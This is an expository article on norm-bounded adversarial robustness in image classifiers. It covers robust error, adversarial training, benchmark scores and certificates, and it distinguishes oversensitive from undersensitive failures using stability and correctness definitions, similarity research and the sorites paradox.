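# Norm-bounded robustness and human classes: oversensitive and undersensitive classifiers

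## Norms, adversarial examples and the true label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Researchers usually call a classifier robust if its answer stays the same under every change to the image whose size, measured by a mathematical distance, is below a set limit. The subject goes back more than a decade, to the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets them wrong.

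Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 to produce an image that people read as a 5 but an overly robust classifier still labels a 3. Ordinary classifiers make the opposite mistake. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard network labels 94.78% of small test photographs correctly, but an attack can change its label for every one of those photographs, often with a change too faint for people to notice.

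The network that changes its answer over an invisible edit is oversensitive. The one that goes on answering 3 is undersensitive. Both words presuppose a correct class for images that nobody has labelled yet, and the literature supplies one by imagining a labelling oracle, a function O that returns the class people would assign to any input, or a "garbage" value if the input belongs to no class. The oracle's answer is the true label. (Which people, looking under what conditions, is a separate problem.)

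### Images, norms and balls

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so a 32-by-32 photograph has 3,072 and a 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which is why papers write distances as fractions with denominator 255. A change of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale changes the stored integer by 8.

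A perturbation Δ is a second list of the same length, added to the image entry by entry. A norm turns that list into a single size. Three are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the entries of Δ that are not zero.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

Take an image of only four pixels and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two entries differ from zero, so its ℓ0 size is 2. Its ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is no norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count, but the name has stuck.)

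The choice of norm matters because it can change which of two edits counts as larger. Turning 20 black pixels of a digit white gives an ℓ0 size of 20, an ℓ2 size of about 4.5 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ0 size of 784, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. The first edit is much smaller than the second under ℓ0 but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

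The norm ball around an image x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a box in which each value in the image can change by up to ε, independently of the others. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, and with ε = 8/255 an attacker may change all of them at once. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes that perturbation but includes one that changes a single value by 0.5, which the box excludes. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the radius.

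### Robust error, and whose label it uses

Tramèr and colleagues write the robust error of a classifier f, at radius ε, as an expected worst case:

robust error = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

The expectation E runs over images x with their labels y, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. An image therefore counts as an error if any perturbation in the ball makes f output a label other than y, even if f is correct on the rest of the ball. Robust accuracy, the share of images that f labels correctly everywhere in the ball, is one minus robust error.

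The label y in this formula is the unperturbed image's label, and the formula treats it as correct throughout the ball, without using the oracle's label for x + Δ. Suppose the ball around the handwritten 3 is large enough to include the edited image that people read as a 5. A classifier that labels the edited image 5 agrees with people but is counted as making a robust error, while one that answers 3 throughout the ball is counted as correct.

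Adversarial training is the standard way to lower robust error. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe it as finding the network weights that minimise the average, over training images, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. In practice, a short search is used to find that largest loss. The search starts from a random perturbation inside the ball. In each of ten rounds, it computes which direction raises the loss for every number in the image, moves each number a fixed step in that direction (2/255 in their case), and clips any number more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. The training procedure then updates the weights on the resulting image, with the original label y. The ten rounds make each training iteration take about nine times as much computation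 as a regular one. The benefit is fairly narrow. According to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the method stabilises a model's classifications under norm-bounded perturbations of natural images.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can search a whole ball in thousands of dimensions. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. That count is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a new attack might succeed where the known ones failed. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test an adversarially trained model on 50 photographs. The model keeps the right label on 29 of them under a simple attack, but the same model with the same ball keeps only 26 under two stronger attacks. To make figures comparable, the public RobustBench leaderboard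 scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's internal gradients while others use only its outputs. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that the classifier gives the same answer on every input in a stated set. One common method starts with an interval for each number in the image, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the score for class y exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer. The intervals tend to be wider than the true ranges, so the method misses some images on which the classifier is stable, and the certified share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.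 One digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined is certified for 87% of test images to return the original label y on every input within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Like the definition of robust error, the proof does not use the oracle.

### The three datasets and the current scores

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Usual radius |
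| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 784 | 0.3 in ℓ∞ |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes such as horse, ship and truck | 3,072 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
| ImageNet | larger colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 150,528 | 4/255 in ℓ∞, or 3 in ℓ2 |

The MNIST radius is by far the largest. At about 76/255, it lets every pixel change by nearly a third of the range from black to white. High robustness at such radii is feasible on MNIST because the images are so simple, and by 2020 many researchers considered the dataset close to solved.

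On the photographs, ordinary training gives no robustness. Croce and colleagues list a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images and a standard ImageNet network with 76.52%, and both have 0.00% robust accuracy. For the best robust models, the sources differ by a few points. The CIFAR-10 table of Croce and colleagues ranks the largest model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from the leaderboard, instead ranks a MeanSparse model first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies a network after its adversarial training, and the table of Croce and colleagues ranks this model second, at 73.10%. The most likely explanation is that Bunzel counts only AutoAttack results, while the leaderboard's maintainers want the lowest robust accuracy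 that any attack has achieved.

ImageNet has the same discrepancy, with a best score of 59.68% in the table and 62.12% in the survey. Scores also depend on the choice of test images. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images for a network that the table lists at 59.56%. Gaps of two or three points between sources therefore deserve little attention, but the larger gap reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) is worth noting. Its very large network, trained on images gathered from the web, beat the previous ImageNet record in ℓ∞ by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% in the table, the new figure is about 71%. The table does not include this network, and nearly all the ImageNet models that Bunzel surveyed used no additional training data.

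As of late 2026, the best classifiers keep the original label throughout the ball for about three quarters of CIFAR-10 images and 60% to 71% of ImageNet images, depending on how much training data one allows. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, since its newest entry as of July 2026 was from 2024. Robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

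### Why norms, and what they assume

The broadest definition of an adversarial example covers any input x* that an attacker has constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*), meaning that the classifier disagrees with people. It sets no limit on distance. Using this definition in training would require people to label every candidate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten search steps on each produce half a million candidates in a single pass through the data, and training takes hundreds of passes. A computer can calculate a perturbation's norm without human labels by going through its entries once. If the perturbation falls outside the ℓ∞ ball, clipping each entry brings it back in.

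The substitution is convenient, but justifying it also requires an assumption, which Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly and which is examined here. They assume that no perturbation within the radius changes the true label, so O(x + Δ) = O(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. If this holds, the original label y is right across the whole ball, and a classifier that is stable there also agrees with people. If it fails, robust error penalizes a classifier for changing its label when people would, and adversarial training trains it to keep the original label.

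The assumption is about human judgement, so neither attacks on the classifier nor proofs about it can show whether the assumption is true. It may also hold for one norm, radius or image and fail for another. With a radius of 4/255 on a photograph, no pixel value changes by more than 4 on a 255-step scale, and the assumption seems safe for most images. With a radius of 0.3 on a handwritten digit, it is much less obvious, because a faint stroke can vanish or a new one appear within that limit.

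## What "robust" can require, and the two ways to fail

The word "robust" is ambiguous if the true label changes somewhere inside the ball, as with the handwritten 3 that becomes a 5. Researchers may use it to mean either that the classifier should keep answering 3, because the image started out as a 3, or that it should answer 5.

Learning theorists write h for the classifier and h∗ for the true labelling, another name for the labelling oracle. Let x be an original input and z any input in the norm ball around it. Four requirements are in use, and a classifier meets a given requirement at x if the corresponding condition below holds for every z in the ball.

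| Requirement | Condition | Names in the literature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | h(z) = h∗(x) | stability loss, corrupted instance, constant in the ball |
| Correctness | h(z) = h∗(z) | true label loss, error region, exact in the ball |
| Restricted correctness | h(z) = h∗(z) wherever h∗(z) = h∗(x) | constrained adversary loss |
| Unchanged prediction | h(z) = h(x) | prediction change, local consistency |

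Most of these names come from attempts to organize the literature. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that papers compared the classifier's answer on the perturbed input with one of three things: the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), the true label of the perturbed input ("error region"), or the classifier's own answer on the original input ("prediction change"). The "in the ball" names are from Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, list the restricted version, in which an attack counts only if it keeps the true label, and a variant of stability for attackers who want one particular outcome. For example, a loan applicant has a reason to alter the application only if it would otherwise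 be rejected.

Most of the field measures robust error by counting violations of stability. Theorists have not agreed on which notion to prefer. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both chose correctness as their default, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that correctness has received much less study than stability. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three of the 2018 notions but leaves correctness out of its analysis, on the grounds that the other two are "more natural".

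### Which requirement implies which

Correctness implies restricted correctness, since a classifier that is right on the whole ball is also right on the part where the true label stays the same. Stability implies restricted correctness too, because if h(z) = h∗(x) throughout the ball, then h(z) = h∗(z) wherever h∗(z) = h∗(x). Balcan and colleagues state both implications.

Stability also implies unchanged prediction. The ball contains x itself, so a stable classifier is right at x and gives every other z the same answer. The converse holds provided the classifier is right at x. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, split the usual robust loss in this way. The loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels x or if some input within the radius gets a different answer from x, and 0 otherwise.

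Neither of stability and correctness implies the other. Suppose that a classifier meets both at x. Then, for every z in the ball,

h∗(z) = h(z) = h∗(x).

The first equality is correctness and the second is stability. Together they force the true label to be the same on the whole ball. Conversely, if the true label is constant on the ball, stability and correctness are the same condition. So if even one input in the ball has a different true label, no classifier can meet both requirements at x, however well its designers train it. Weakening stability to unchanged prediction does not help, because a correct classifier with an unchanged prediction has h∗(z) = h(z) = h(x) = h∗(x), which again makes the true label constant. (Inputs that belong to no class need an exemption. An ordinary classifier has to name a class, so it can never match the oracle's "garbage" value, and the correctness requirement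 should cover only inputs that people would assign to a class.)

A perfect classifier, with h = h∗ everywhere, therefore fails stability at every x whose ball crosses a class boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case in which the inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label, so at a radius of one bit the true labelling fails stability at every input.

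Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, found the same conflict in a problem with probabilistic labels. Each input was one number, and the radius was 1. They trained a small network on 60,000 examples to minimise the standard robust error, and it settled on class probabilities that differed from the true ones. This happened because the true probabilities do not minimise that error, not because there was too little data. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox.

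### A one-dimensional example

A simple example shows the effect on a robustness score. Each input is a number, and its true label is "plus" if the number is 0 or more and "minus" if it is below 0. The test set consists of 0.3 (plus) and −0.9 (minus), and the radius is 0.5. The ball around 0.3 runs from −0.2 to 0.8, and the ball around −0.9 from −1.4 to −0.4.

A classifier that answers plus from −0.3 upwards has a robust accuracy of 100%, because it answers plus everywhere between −0.2 and 0.8 and minus everywhere between −1.4 and −0.4. But it is wrong on every input from −0.3 up to 0, and most of those inputs lie inside the ball around 0.3. The classifier with its threshold at 0 makes no mistakes, yet its robust accuracy is 50%, because it answers minus between −0.2 and 0, which counts as a failure at 0.3.

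The next table adds two more classifiers and gives the number of test inputs, out of two, at which each requirement holds.

| Classifier | Stability | Correctness | Restricted correctness | Unchanged prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold at −0.3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold at 0 (the true labelling) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers plus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

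The true labelling scores higher than all the others only under correctness. Under restricted correctness, it scores the same as the threshold at −0.3, because restricted correctness excludes inputs whose label has changed.

The conflict gets worse as the radius grows. Up to a radius of 0.3, the true labelling scores 100% robust accuracy. Between 0.3 and 0.6, some classifiers still score 100%, but all of them misclassify some inputs just below 0. From 0.6 onwards, the two balls meet, and no classifier can score 100% because it would have to label the inputs they share both plus and minus.

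In general, a perfect score is possible only if test inputs with different labels lie more than twice the radius apart. These two inputs are 1.2 apart, so they pass that check at a radius of 0.5. Passing doesn't show that stability and correctness agree, because the check uses only the distance between the inputs, and the problem here comes from where the true boundary lies between them.

Diochnos and colleagues worked out a case in which the definitions disagree by a large factor. Each input is a string of random bits, and each rule outputs yes only if all the bits on its list are 1. They measure robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip to change a rule's output, which is k/2 + 2^(−k) for a rule with k bits on its list.

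Suppose a learned rule has 100 bits on its list and the true rule has only five of them. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips. An attacker can usually make it wrong with far fewer, about 2.5 on average, by setting the five bits that matter to 1. The true answer is then yes, but the learned rule almost always still answers no. No attacker can make the true rule wrong, yet it scores only 2.53 on the prediction-change measure. By that measure, the learned rule is about 20 times as robust as the true one.

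### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity, defined

Both failures start from an input x that the classifier labels correctly, so h(x) = h∗(x).

- The classifier is oversensitive at x if some z in the ball has h∗(z) = h∗(x) but h(z) ≠ h(x).
- The classifier is undersensitive at x if some z in the ball belongs to a different class, so that h∗(z) ≠ h∗(x), but h(z) = h(x).

The definition of undersensitivity comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who exclude edits that turn a digit into garbage. Their definition of oversensitivity does not state that the true label must stay the same, because they assume at that point that no edit within the radius changes it. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), which deals with text, includes this requirement in the definition, so a classifier does not count as oversensitive for changing its answer when people change theirs.

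Authors use several other pairs of names for the same two failures, and Chen and colleagues list most of them. Oversensitive examples are also called "sensitivity-based" or "perturbation-based", and undersensitive ones "invariance-based". Some papers on language use "over-sensitive" and "over-stable". Chen and colleagues prefer "fickle" and "obstinate".

At a correctly labelled x, restricted correctness holds exactly when the classifier is not oversensitive. If there are only two classes, correctness holds exactly when the classifier is neither oversensitive nor undersensitive. With more classes, a classifier can also fail in a way that neither definition covers. For example, if an edit turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier outputs 8, its output has changed, as it should, but to the wrong class.

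Stability rules out oversensitivity. But it also guarantees undersensitivity whenever the ball contains an edit that changes the class, because a stable classifier gives the edited input the same label as the original. Proving that a classifier is stable on such a ball therefore also proves that it misclassifies some inputs in the ball.

Both definitions above limit the distance between x and z, but an earlier definition of undersensitivity did not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, count any pair of inputs with different true labels and G(x) = G(z), where G may be the classifier's final answer or the output of any layer inside the network.

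Tramèr and colleagues explain that this version is trivial when applied to a classifier's final answers. An attacker who starts from an image of an 8 only has to find an image of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Almost any imperfect classifier has such an error, so finding one shows only that the classifier makes mistakes. The distance limit gives the definition some content again, because the attacker has to find an image of a different class close to x.

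The unbounded version is more informative for inner layers. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a digit classifier that first thresholds every pixel at 0.5, making it fully black or fully white. An image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical at this step, and no later layer can tell them apart.

One classifier can have both failures at different inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues took points in 500 dimensions, each lying on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still labels nearly 100% of test points correctly. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, increasing the size of the ignored coordinates and shrinking the rest, until the classifier's label changes to "inner", which is oversensitivity. An attacker can also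 move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is undersensitivity. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so someone who tests only for oversensitivity will find no failures on the inner sphere.

### Should robustness be kept separate from correctness?

Some researchers think that a definition of robustness should leave out correctness. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) make this a postulate in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*. In their framework, robustness is "orthogonal to accuracy", and a classifier that gives every input the same label is always maximally robust. They treat accuracy as a separate objective, measured separately, and do not think such a classifier is any good.

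The best argument for this position is practical. Checking that a prediction stays unchanged takes only the label of x, which every test set already has, whereas checking that it is correct would also require people to label the perturbed inputs. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, conclude that when the true label of the perturbed input is unknown, the only option is to optimise for consistency alongside accuracy on the original inputs.

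The advantage is even larger when a classifier is in use and no labels are available. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image, proposes a certified stability score for this situation. The score uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as the reference.

A further problem with correctness, which Zhang and Sun show, is that no classifier can be guaranteed to be right on the whole ball if people are unsure how to label even one input in it. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

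Sometimes stability is desirable. If rain has smudged a digit on an envelope, the post office needs the digit the sender wrote, even if most people would now read it as another one. The term "corrupted instance" reflects this idea. But the classifier receives only z and must assign it one label, whether z is a damaged 3 or an undamaged 5. In the one-dimensional example, −0.1 could be a corrupted copy of 0.3 or an original input. The better label depends on how often each case occurs, and the norm of the perturbation carries no information about that.

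The checkability argument seems right, but it only justifies measuring stability. People usually conclude from the measurement that the classifier can be trusted inside the ball, and this doesn't follow, even when accuracy is reported alongside robustness. For example, the classifier with its threshold at −0.3 labels both test inputs correctly and gives the same label throughout each ball, but that label is wrong on part of one ball.

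Zhang and Sun make the general point that a label that is correct for the input at the centre is not necessarily correct for nearby inputs. If it always were, one could move in small steps from any input to any other without the true label changing, so every input would belong to the same class.

Tibo and colleagues in effect supply the missing premise themselves. They consider random perturbations and prove a lower bound on accuracy after perturbation. Write α for the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, δ for the share of perturbations that change the classifier's answer and λ for the share that change the true label. Then

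accuracy on perturbed inputs ≥ α − δ − λ.

With α = 95%, δ = 2% and λ = 1%, the classifier is right on at least 92% of perturbed inputs. If 40% of the perturbations change the true label, the guarantee drops to 53%, even though the classifier and its robustness score are unchanged. Accuracy and robustness are measurable in the usual way, but finding λ means asking people, so inferring accuracy on perturbed inputs from robustness requires human judgement.

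Some recent work states this limit. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, and that requiring more stability than necessary can lead to wrong predictions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, points out that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can also get a certificate, but the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the true labels while in use, and the survey finds that no current approach comes close.

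Balcan and colleagues do guarantee correctness, but only by assuming that the true labelling belongs to a known family of classifiers. Their method guarantees an answer only where all the classifiers in that family that fit the training data agree on it.

Suppose that the family consists of all thresholds on the number line and that the training data are 0.3, labelled plus, and −0.9, labelled minus. Every threshold above −0.9 and up to 0.3 fits. The method therefore guarantees plus from 0.3 upwards and minus from −0.9 downwards. It guarantees nothing in between, where the threshold at −0.3 makes its errors. A guarantee of stability at radius 0.5 covers only inputs from 0.8 upwards and from −1.4 downwards, because the training data must then determine the label of every original from which an attacker could have started.

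For human classes of photographs, nobody has written down a family of labellings that contains the true one and is narrow enough for its members to agree on many photographs. Balcan and colleagues also leave open how to run their method efficiently for neural networks.

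## What people mean by "the same class"

Oversensitivity and undersensitivity both depend on whether two inputs have the same true label. The norm ball is a substitute for having the same label. People who use it variously mean that nearby images look identical, that they are similar, or that people would put them in the same class. Each of these can hold without the others, except that images that look identical also look similar.

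| Two inputs | Look identical | Look similar | Same class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph of a cat, before and after a change of 1/255 per value | yes | yes | yes |
| A photograph of a cat, before and after someone scratches it | no | yes | yes |
| A handwritten 3, before and after a faint stroke closes it into an 8 | no | yes | no |
| A photograph of a long-haired cat and one of a hairless cat | no | not very | yes |
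| A glass of water and a glass of hydrochloric acid | yes | yes | no |

The example of the two glasses comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), where he adds that the difference matters if one is thirsty. Their class depends on something no viewer can see. A labelling oracle that sees only images would give photographs of the two glasses the same label, since a person who cannot tell two images apart has no reason to label them differently. Looking identical is therefore fairly good evidence that two images belong to the same class, but only very small edits leave an image looking identical to the original.

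### Noticing a change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice adversarial perturbations of different sizes. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images of birds, 224 by 224 pixels. These were ten photographs in five versions each, the original and one adversarially perturbed version at each of the ℓ∞ radii 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. After seeing examples of clean, faintly perturbed and strongly perturbed images, participants judged whether each image was perturbed.

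The participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They noticed most of those at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, but the participants weren't simply answering "perturbed" every time, because then they would have caught the faint ones too. Ordinary networks fail at much smaller perturbations. One network's accuracy at naming bird species drops from 73.72% on clean photographs to 0.15% at 1/255, a clear case of oversensitivity.

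Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. This makes sense if an attacker has to get past a human operator who sees the same images. But someone can notice grain all over a photograph of a sparrow and still call it a sparrow. The participants never had to name the bird, so their responses don't show whether the perturbations would change the label they gave it.

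### Why similarity makes a poor distance

Since people notice most perturbations of 8/255, at least on photographs of this size, the usual radius can't be justified by invisibility. The next candidate is similarity, and Tramèr and colleagues describe norms as the default measure of it in computer vision. The distance that a norm defines has three properties:

- Minimality: every input is at distance 0 from itself, and no distance is smaller.
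- Symmetry: x is as far from z as z is from x.
- The triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky calls the symmetry of human similarity judgements "apparently false". Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, and the average rating was higher when the question compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

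An experiment with block letters is closer to image classification. In it, 32 people saw pairs of letters, flashed one after the other for about a thousandth of a second each, and said whether the two were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is contained in E, and 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard.

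Tversky explains the asymmetry with a formula that compares lists of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is, then

similarity of a to b = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A).

People focus on the thing they are comparing, so its own features weigh more, and α is larger than β. For example, suppose the features are straight lines, f counts them, and θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The letter F has three lines, and E has the same three plus one more. The similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, but the similarity of E to F is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. No norm can reproduce this asymmetry, because z is in the ball around x exactly when x is in the ball around z.

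Tversky argues against the triangle inequality with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky concedes that this does not refute the inequality, because ratings have no fixed zero and one can add the same constant to every dissimilarity until the inequality holds. Tversky and Gati later found stronger evidence against the inequality in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*. In experiments with house plants, schematic faces and other figures, things that differed in two separate ways seemed further apart than the inequality allows, assuming that distances along a single dimension add up.

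Someone designing a classifier could reasonably decide that these results alone don't justify giving up norms. The asymmetries are modest, and Tversky accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts.

Goodman's harder objection is that two things are similar only in some respect, and which respects count depends on who is comparing them. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the luggage by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its destination. If every class of things counts as a property, any two things in a universe of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so counting shared properties makes every pair equally similar. One therefore has to decide which properties matter and how much. A pixel norm makes that decision by treating all pixels alike, so a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 counts the same as an equally large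 smudge in the corner.

Goodman applies this to letters too. A lower-case "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". Restricting the comparison to the relevant respect doesn't help, because the only respect that all a's reliably share is being a's, and then "similar" adds nothing to "same letter". A norm ball's distance is not guaranteed to follow the classes if it is defined without reference to them. Defining it as similarity with respect to class would require the labels, which the norm was meant to make unnecessary.

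In psychology, *Respects for Similarity* (Medin and colleagues, 1993) cites earlier work according to which the weight of a feature varies with context and task, so two things have no single degree of similarity. A distance measure could still work well for one task, such as reading digits, but we can't expect it to suit every set of classes.

### The chain argument

Even an excellent measure of similarity would run into trouble if every input had to share its label with all its near neighbours. The argument, which Zhang and Sun use in brief, has three premises:

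1. Any two inputs at most ε apart have the same label.
2. A chain of inputs connects any two inputs, with neighbours in the chain at most ε apart.
3. If a has the same label as b, and b has the same label as c, then a has the same label as c.

It follows that all inputs have the same label.

The second premise is easy to check. A photograph of a cat becomes a photograph of a truck in 32 steps if each step moves every pixel value 1/32 of the original distance towards its value in the truck photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value moves by more than 1/32 per step, which is just under 8/255. The images in between look like double exposures. The same method connects any two images of the same size. It takes 64 steps at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, and four at the MNIST radius of 0.3.

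The third premise follows from what "same label" means, so the first premise must be false for any labelling that uses more than one label, whether a classifier or people assign the labels. The assumption that no perturbation within the radius changes the true label can hold at many inputs, but not every one.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that if the features are real numbers, no classifier that gives more than one answer is stable at every input, however small the radius. In their single-feature example, the training inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1, and a standard program learns a threshold at about 0.6946. The nearest training input is 0.7, so the classifier passes a stability test on the training inputs at any radius below 0.0054, but it isn't stable at the threshold itself for any radius.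 The result also holds for discrete inputs, as long as the radius permits at least one change.

The theorem rules out a certificate for every input at once, but a certificate for 0.7 at a radius of 0.004 covers only the inputs from 0.696 to 0.704, and it is correct for those. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be.

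### The sorites paradox

The chain argument resembles the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. In the paradox, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never makes a heap out of something that wasn't one, so a million grains are not a heap. Philosophers call the second premise tolerance, the idea that a word such as "heap" or "tall" still applies after a sufficiently small change.

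Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, express tolerance as a bound on distance. If a is short, and the heights of a and b differ by at most a millimetre, then b is short. A thousand such steps, starting from a man 1.2 metres tall, lead to the conclusion that a man 2.2 metres tall is short. If we replace height with pixels and "is short" with "is a cat", tolerance becomes the requirement that the label be constant in a ball around every input.

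One might try to escape by shrinking the radius near the boundary. Dean and Sanders describe a version of the paradox, the covering sorites, that blocks this move. Suppose that every point on the line from the cat to the truck has some neighbourhood, however small, in which the label is constant. By a standard theorem of analysis, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the line. They overlap, so the label passes from one to the next all the way to the truck. (Images stored as whole numbers avoid this only trivially, because an ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains nothing but the image itself.)

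Most philosophers reject tolerance, but they disagree about what replaces it. On the epistemic view, there is a sharp boundary at a single grain, but nobody can know which grain it is. Supervaluationists say that the word "heap" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, which don't all put the boundary at the same grain. Cases that count as heaps on only some of them are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not.

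A third response treats truth as a matter of degree. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Smith's proposal to replace tolerance with closeness, the principle that a small change in an object makes only a small change in how true a statement about it is. "This is a cat" could then lose about 3% of its truth at each of the 32 steps from cat to truck.

Requiring outputs to be close makes sense for a classifier's class probabilities, which can change gradually, but not for its final label, which has to change abruptly somewhere. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) makes a related point about limiting how fast a classifier's output may change with distance. The limit generally has to be zero to keep the classification constant within a positive radius of every input, but then all inputs at any finite distance from each other must get the same classification.

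### Ways out for a classifier

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to require stability only at data points. Robust accuracy already does this, since it is measured only on the balls around test images. The double exposures between the cat and the truck are not in the test set, so the chain breaks. Izza and Marques-Silva object that if people knew all the inputs in advance they would not need a classifier, and that a distribution learned from data makes other inputs unlikely but not impossible. This objection matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs, but it does not make the requirement of stability at data points inconsistent.

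For a classifier to be stable at the data points, the classes must still be more than twice the radius apart, so that its boundary can sit in the gap between them. But people can still label images in that gap. Tramèr and colleagues stress that people assign labels to many images that the data distribution never produces, such as the handwritten 3 edited to read as a 5.

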